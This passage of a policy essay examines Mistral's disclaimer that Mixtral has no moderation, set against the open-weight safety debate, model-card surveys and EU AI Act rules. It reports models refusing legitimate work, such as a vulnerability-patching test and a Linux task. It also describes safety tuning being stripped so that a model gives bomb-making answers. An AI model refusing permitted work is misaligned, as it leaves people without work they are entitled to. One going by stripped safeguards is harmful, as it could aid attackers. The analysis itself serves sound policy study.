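The same difficulty affects comparisons with closed models. Mazeika and colleagues noted that they could reach Claude and Gemini only through services whose filters they could not remove, so those scores reflect the models and filters together. Zeng and colleagues cautioned that their benchmark treats the model as the entire system, although a real application may add human oversight or other checks. To find out how Mistral's downloadable model behaves on its own, a tester has to run the weights directly, without a filter and with either a known system prompt or none.

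## How the disclaimer was used in the debate over open-weight models

On 11 December 2023, the day of Mistral's blog post, the Wharton business school professor Ethan Mollick wrote on X that a free model had beaten GPT-3.5 and that "It has no safety guardrails". He saw good things in the release too, but thought regulators and IT security experts should note that "the genie is out of the bottle". Dataconomy's *Mistral AI’s Mixtral 8x7B surpasses GPT-3.5, shaking up the AI world* (2023) reprinted Mollick's post in full.

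VentureBeat reported Mollick's remark the same day, as a possible problem for governments and good news for people tired of OpenAI's content policies, who now had a model of similar quality that would write what other models refused to. Neither article cites the model card. Mollick's post doesn't cite it either, or explain how he knew.

The newsletter Interconnects quoted Mistral's blog post instead of the card, using the line about prompting Mixtral to ban some outputs. It also described a "safe mode" in Mistral's paid service, which adds a system prompt with instructions to be safe. Two days later, the legal scholar Philipp Hacker used Mixtral as his main example of what the EU's new AI law had left out, in Verfassungsblog's *What's Missing from the EU AI Act* (2023). He described the model without quoting the card.

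Few people seem to have quoted the Mixtral card in the policy debate. Microsoft's catalogue reprints the disclaimer, but no policy paper, consultation response or safety rating is known to quote it, though some may. CDT (2024), a US digital rights group, defended open models as a class in its comments to the US government and listed Mistral as one example among many. The SimpleSafetyTests paper does quote the Mistral 7B version of the disclaimer. The disclaimer mattered mainly because it stated in one sentence a position that Mistral's chief executive was defending in public.

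### Mensch's argument

Arthur Mensch set out that position on 4 October 2023, a week after the release of Mistral 7B. According to Sifted's *It is up to developers — not builders — to make AI safe* (2023), the model would explain in detail how to make a bomb, which ChatGPT, Bard and Llama refused to do. "It was not a mistake," Mensch said. He thought the safest approach was to build a model that can answer anything and then instruct it on what not to answer. He compared a model to a programming language, which people can use to write malware as well as ordinary software, and said that responsibility for safe distribution "lies with the application maker". But he accepted that companies like Mistral should give developers the tools to add guardrails.

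The following month, EU negotiators were arguing over whether the AI Act should cover foundation models, the large general-purpose models that developers build products on. "We don't regulate the C language because one can use it to develop malware," Mensch wrote in a statement that Willison (2023) quoted on his blog. He wanted lawmakers to ban the malware instead. On 11 December he discussed open models in *Safety in Numbers* (Midha and Mensch, 2023), a podcast from Andreessen Horowitz, the investment firm that had just led Mistral's $415 million funding round. *Open Models (w/ Arthur Mensch) and Video Models (w/ Stefano Ermon)* (Midha, Mensch and Ermon, 2024) quotes his December interview with the firm: "There's no point in regulating something that is neutral in itself."

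Mensch was right that one model can serve very different products, which need different limits. But his comparison with C leaves out that a chat model can write some malware for a would-be criminal who can't, whereas a C compiler is little use to that person. Mensch also assumed that an application maker stands between the model and the user, but anyone can download an instruct model and talk to it directly. His division of responsibility works for honest developers but does very little about dishonest ones, since a person who wants bomb instructions won't add a filter to block them.

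Campaigners at the Future of Life Institute made a related objection at the time. Germany, France and Italy had proposed exempting foundation models from the AI Act, and the institute's *Protect the EU AI Act* says this was presumably to protect Mistral and the German company Aleph Alpha. The institute was unconvinced by the argument that lawmakers regulate no other product at the level of the model.

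Mensch later softened towards the AI Act. In March 2025 he called it premature and too focused on technology, but "in a workable state" (Bertuzzi, 2025). He remained dismissive of the critics, telling CNBC in September 2026 that the US safety debate had been "a cover for the negligence of some of our competitors" (Constantin, 2026). He also said that companies need systems to contain AI agents, which can do unexpected things when they have many tools, and that Mistral gives its customers software to monitor them. This position still leaves safety largely to whoever deploys the model, but unlike his 2023 argument, it takes into account how models behave as well as how people use them.

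Mistral's practice has changed more than Mensch's argument. It released Mixtral's weights three days before it explained them. When Mistral announced its much larger Mistral Large 4 on 6 October 2026, it scheduled the release of the weights for the end of the month so that security companies, vetted partners and state authorities could first try to make the model misbehave. These testers got a version with "reduced moderation", so the public preview evidently had some moderation. The delay suggests that Mistral no longer treats publishing weights as neutral in every case, though it doesn't show that the company regretted releasing Mixtral, because Large 4 is far more capable.

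### Would safety tuning have made a difference?

The simplest objection to the disclaimer is that admitting a risk does not reduce it. Mozilla Foundation's *The AI Act and Foundation Models Considerations for Trilogue* argued that developers should not be able to shed responsibility by ruling out high-risk uses in "a boilerplate legal disclaimer". It was criticising a proposal from EU governments, and Mistral's disclaimer doesn't rule out any use. But the reasoning also applies to Mistral's disclaimer, because a sentence on a web page doesn't change the model.

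Hacker gave an economic version of this objection. He argued that fixing a fault once in the model is cheaper than fixing it a thousand times in the products that people build with it. He cited an estimate that complying with safety rules would add about 1% to the development cost of a model like the one behind ChatGPT. His argument is a good one for the case of honest developers, because nearly everyone who builds a public chatbot needs it not to give instructions for suicide, and Mistral left each of them to arrange that separately. They could learn from the disclaimer that they had to do this, but only if they read it, and some hosts left it out.

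The argument is much weaker against deliberate misuse, because people can remove safety tuning from a model they have downloaded. Harris (2023), in *How to Regulate Unsecured "Open-Source" AI*, gave the example of Llama 2, which Meta released with safety features and a 27-page guide to responsible use. Other developers then published "Llama 2 Uncensored", which one of Harris's students installed on a laptop in 15 minutes. The student got a compelling, if not fully coherent, answer about building a bomb. If Mistral had tuned Mixtral for safety, somebody would probably have published an untuned version soon afterwards.

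Hacker agreed that people can easily remove safety layers, sometimes by accident, so both he and Harris wanted limits on release itself. Harris, a former Meta employee writing four days before Mixtral came out, named Mistral among the companies he was worried about. He pointed out that a developer can't monitor what people do with downloaded weights, limit how much they generate or recall a version that turns out to be dangerous, which makes each release "an irreversible imposition of risk upon society". Hugging Face eventually took down GPT-4chan, a model its creator had trained to produce hate speech, but people had already downloaded it more than 1,500 times and it remained available elsewhere.

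Harris's and Hacker's proposals would both have covered Mixtral, and a more detailed warning would have changed little for either of them. Harris wanted a pause on releases of this kind and suggested treating a model as higher-risk if it met any one of several criteria, such as having more than 10 billion parameters (Mixtral has 46.7 billion). Hacker wanted to prohibit the full open release of models from about the level of GPT-3.5, which Mistral said Mixtral matched, and to let people use such models through hosted services instead.

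Their case depends on how much harm a model of that level makes possible, and they wrote too early to have any evidence about Mixtral. The opposing argument has a similar gap. *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023) warns that restrictions could leave the most powerful models in the hands of those who can afford to train them or are willing to steal them, and who could then become more powerful than any state. Mixtral was a strong open model but never one of the most powerful. It was at about the level of OpenAI's previous generation, so the worst fears and greatest hopes about open weights don't fit it very well.

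### What refusals cost

Defenders of unmoderated models usually start by pointing out that deployers have different needs. Interconnects wrote that consumer products need filters while business ones may not, and admitted that this was a gross oversimplification. Mistral made the same point about filters in *Introducing Shieldstral*, published in August 2026, noting that content can be fine in a cybersecurity research tool and harmful on a mental health platform. Shieldstral is a small, downloadable filter. Developers write their own rule as a yes-or-no question, such as whether a text promotes violence, and the filter returns a score.

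Mensch had promised this kind of tool in 2023, but it came slowly. Mistral 7B's users got a suggested system prompt and a moderation prompt within weeks. The company's hosted filter followed eleven months after Mixtral, and Shieldstral almost two years after that. In the meantime, "the application maker" had to build most of the protection or get it from somebody else.

Built-in refusals also have a drawback, which is that they can block legitimate work. Llama 2's refusal to help with a Linux process was a fairly trivial example. Mistral gave a more serious one when it announced Large 4. On a test in which a model has to reproduce a real software vulnerability and then patch it, Mistral reported a score of 82% for Large 4 and near zero for Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, because those two refuse the task. The figures are Mistral's own, but defenders do often have to prove that a flaw is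 real before anyone will fix it. Attackers need the same proof, so the refusals are a trade-off.

Mistral could have tuned the instruct version for safety and still served developers who wanted no refusals, because it had also published the base model. Those developers could have trained their own chat model from it, as Zephyr's developers did with Mistral 7B.

The best defence of the disclaimer is that a plain admission is better than an untested claim of safety. Developers who read that a model is safe may skip their own checks, while those who read that it has no moderation have a reason to add it. Röttger had asked Mistral for this kind of openness. But the admission was also untested. Mistral published no refusal rate for Mixtral, and outside tests later found that it refuses a fair number of harmful requests. Expecting too few refusals is safer than expecting too many for someone building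 a product, but either error is a problem for a researcher.

### Inferring behaviour from missing guardrails

In *Think Like a Person Before Responding* (2025), Ngueajio, Plaza-del-Arco and colleagues studied how language models write replies to hate speech. They used Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2, a smaller relative of Mixtral, to label the sentiment and emotion of the texts. They wrote that the model has no moderation guardrails, "meaning it should have little to no refusals". They gave no source for the lack of guardrails but linked to the model's page on Hugging Face.

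The conclusion doesn't follow, because a model can learn refusals by accident, as Mixtral probably did. This version of Mistral 7B complied with fewer than half of HarmBench's standard harmful requests.

Ngueajio and colleagues measured refusals by the three models that wrote the replies, but not by this model. They searched for stock phrases such as "I cannot provide a counter-narrative". They found no refusals from GPT-4o mini or Llama 3.1, although both had safety training. Cohere's Command R7B refused at most 0.9% of the time, and only on one of the two datasets. So the presence of guardrails was a poor predictor of refusals here too. Refusals depend heavily on what the user asks for, and most safety-tuned models will readily argue against a hateful comment.

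The mistake probably had little effect on the study's results, since the Mistral model only labelled text. In fewer than 0.5% of cases, however, the model did not follow the instructions, and the researchers pasted those texts into Le Chat, Mistral's chat product. Mistral had said in 2024 that it used its moderation filter in Le Chat, so a few of the labels may have come from a system with a moderation mechanism.

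### A survey of 500 model cards

A fuller card would have made such inferences unnecessary. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) examined the 500 most-downloaded open-weight models on Hugging Face as of 11 January 2026. Of these, 99.6% had a model card and 85.0% had an explicit licence, but only 75.2% had safety-specific fields and 21.2% had an acceptable use policy. The amount of safety documentation depended on the developer and was almost unrelated to a model's popularity. Documentation for Mistral's models ranged from sparse to fairly extensive.

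Chae and colleagues measured safety content by searching the cards for keywords, which is a crude method. They do not discuss Mixtral's disclaimer, but it illustrates the problem. Their list includes neither "moderation" nor "guardrails". The only word in the disclaimer that would match is "environments", from the phrase about environments that require moderated outputs, and the search would count it as a mention of environmental impact. If the 75.2% figure rests on the same search, it probably overcounts safety content in some cards and undercounts it in others.

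Their main objection to existing cards is better founded. Developers often warn that a model "may generate harmful content" without saying how they tested it, what failures they saw or what kinds of attack make it less safe. Readers can't check such a warning or do much with it. Mistral's disclaimer is a little better because it names something definite that the model lacks, but a developer still could not tell from it whether Mixtral would refuse almost no harmful requests or half of them.

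Chae and colleagues also want developers to disclose which other models influenced a model's training. This would have been especially useful for Mixtral, whose refusals may have come from other chatbots' answers. Their proposed template has a yes-or-no box for safety-specific tuning, which Mistral could have filled in without running any tests, and a space for how the model responds to direct harmful requests, role-play and gradual escalation.

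Chae and colleagues argue that a list of forbidden uses would not have fitted Mixtral's licence. Apache 2.0 doesn't expressly prohibit such limits, but it gives everyone broad, unconditional rights to use and redistribute the work, which in their view leaves "no doctrinal room" for restrictions. If Mistral had added forbidden uses to the card and kept the licence, the list would have been closer to a request than a rule. The disclaimer avoids this conflict because it doesn't restrict any uses. They propose a modified Apache licence with an acceptable use policy attached, although they accept that developers can rarely see what people do with downloaded weights.

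Chae and colleagues reply to several objections. One is that compulsory disclosures, such as privacy notices, cost a lot and inform hardly anyone. They answer that model cards are for technically capable developers, not ordinary consumers. This is mostly true of Mixtral, which was hard to run at home, but less true of small models like Mistral 7B. Another objection is that developers will present themselves in a flattering light. Chae and colleagues concede this and suggest outside audits and checks by the hosting platforms.

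They say that governance can be enforced without lawsuits, because platforms can remove models or make users acknowledge a safety notice before downloading. Mistral later made people log in and share their contact details to get Mixtral, so it could easily have put the disclaimer on the same form. They answer researchers who fear extra red tape by arguing that clear rules reduce legal uncertainty. They admit that nobody has yet shown that better documentation reduces misuse.

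### What the EU requires

The EU AI Act's rules for general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025. As Chae and colleagues explain, developers must give documentation to companies that build on their models. A form in the EU's code of practice covers the training data, the model's capabilities and limitations, and its intended uses and restrictions. Models under a free and open-source licence are exempt if the developer publishes the weights and information on the model's architecture and use. The exemption does not cover models with "systemic risk", which the law presumes for any model trained with more than 10^25 computing operations.

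Mistral has not said how much computation it used to train Mixtral, but it was almost certainly below that threshold. A common rule of thumb is that training takes six operations per active parameter for each token. With 12.9 billion active parameters, Mistral would have needed about 130 trillion tokens to reach 10^25 operations, whereas Meta trained Llama 2 on 2 trillion. Hacker criticised the threshold in 2023 because developers were learning to make smaller models more capable.

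A card as brief as Mixtral's, together with Mistral's published description of the architecture, would therefore probably be enough for the exemption. The card's long instructions for running the model would help, while the disclaimer would hardly matter. Even with the exemption, the Act as adopted in 2024 requires developers of open models to have a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data, neither of which is in the card. It gives them until August 2027 to do this for models already on the market when the rules took effect.

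Without the exemption, the card would fall well short of the documentation requirements. Mistral described neither the training data nor the intended uses in it, and the disclaimer would only partly answer the question about limitations. The exemption therefore gives developers a reason not to follow Chae and colleagues' advice. If they write limits on use into the licence, it may no longer count as free and open-source, and they would have to provide the full documentation. Keeping Apache 2.0 lets them publish a card with almost no safety information.
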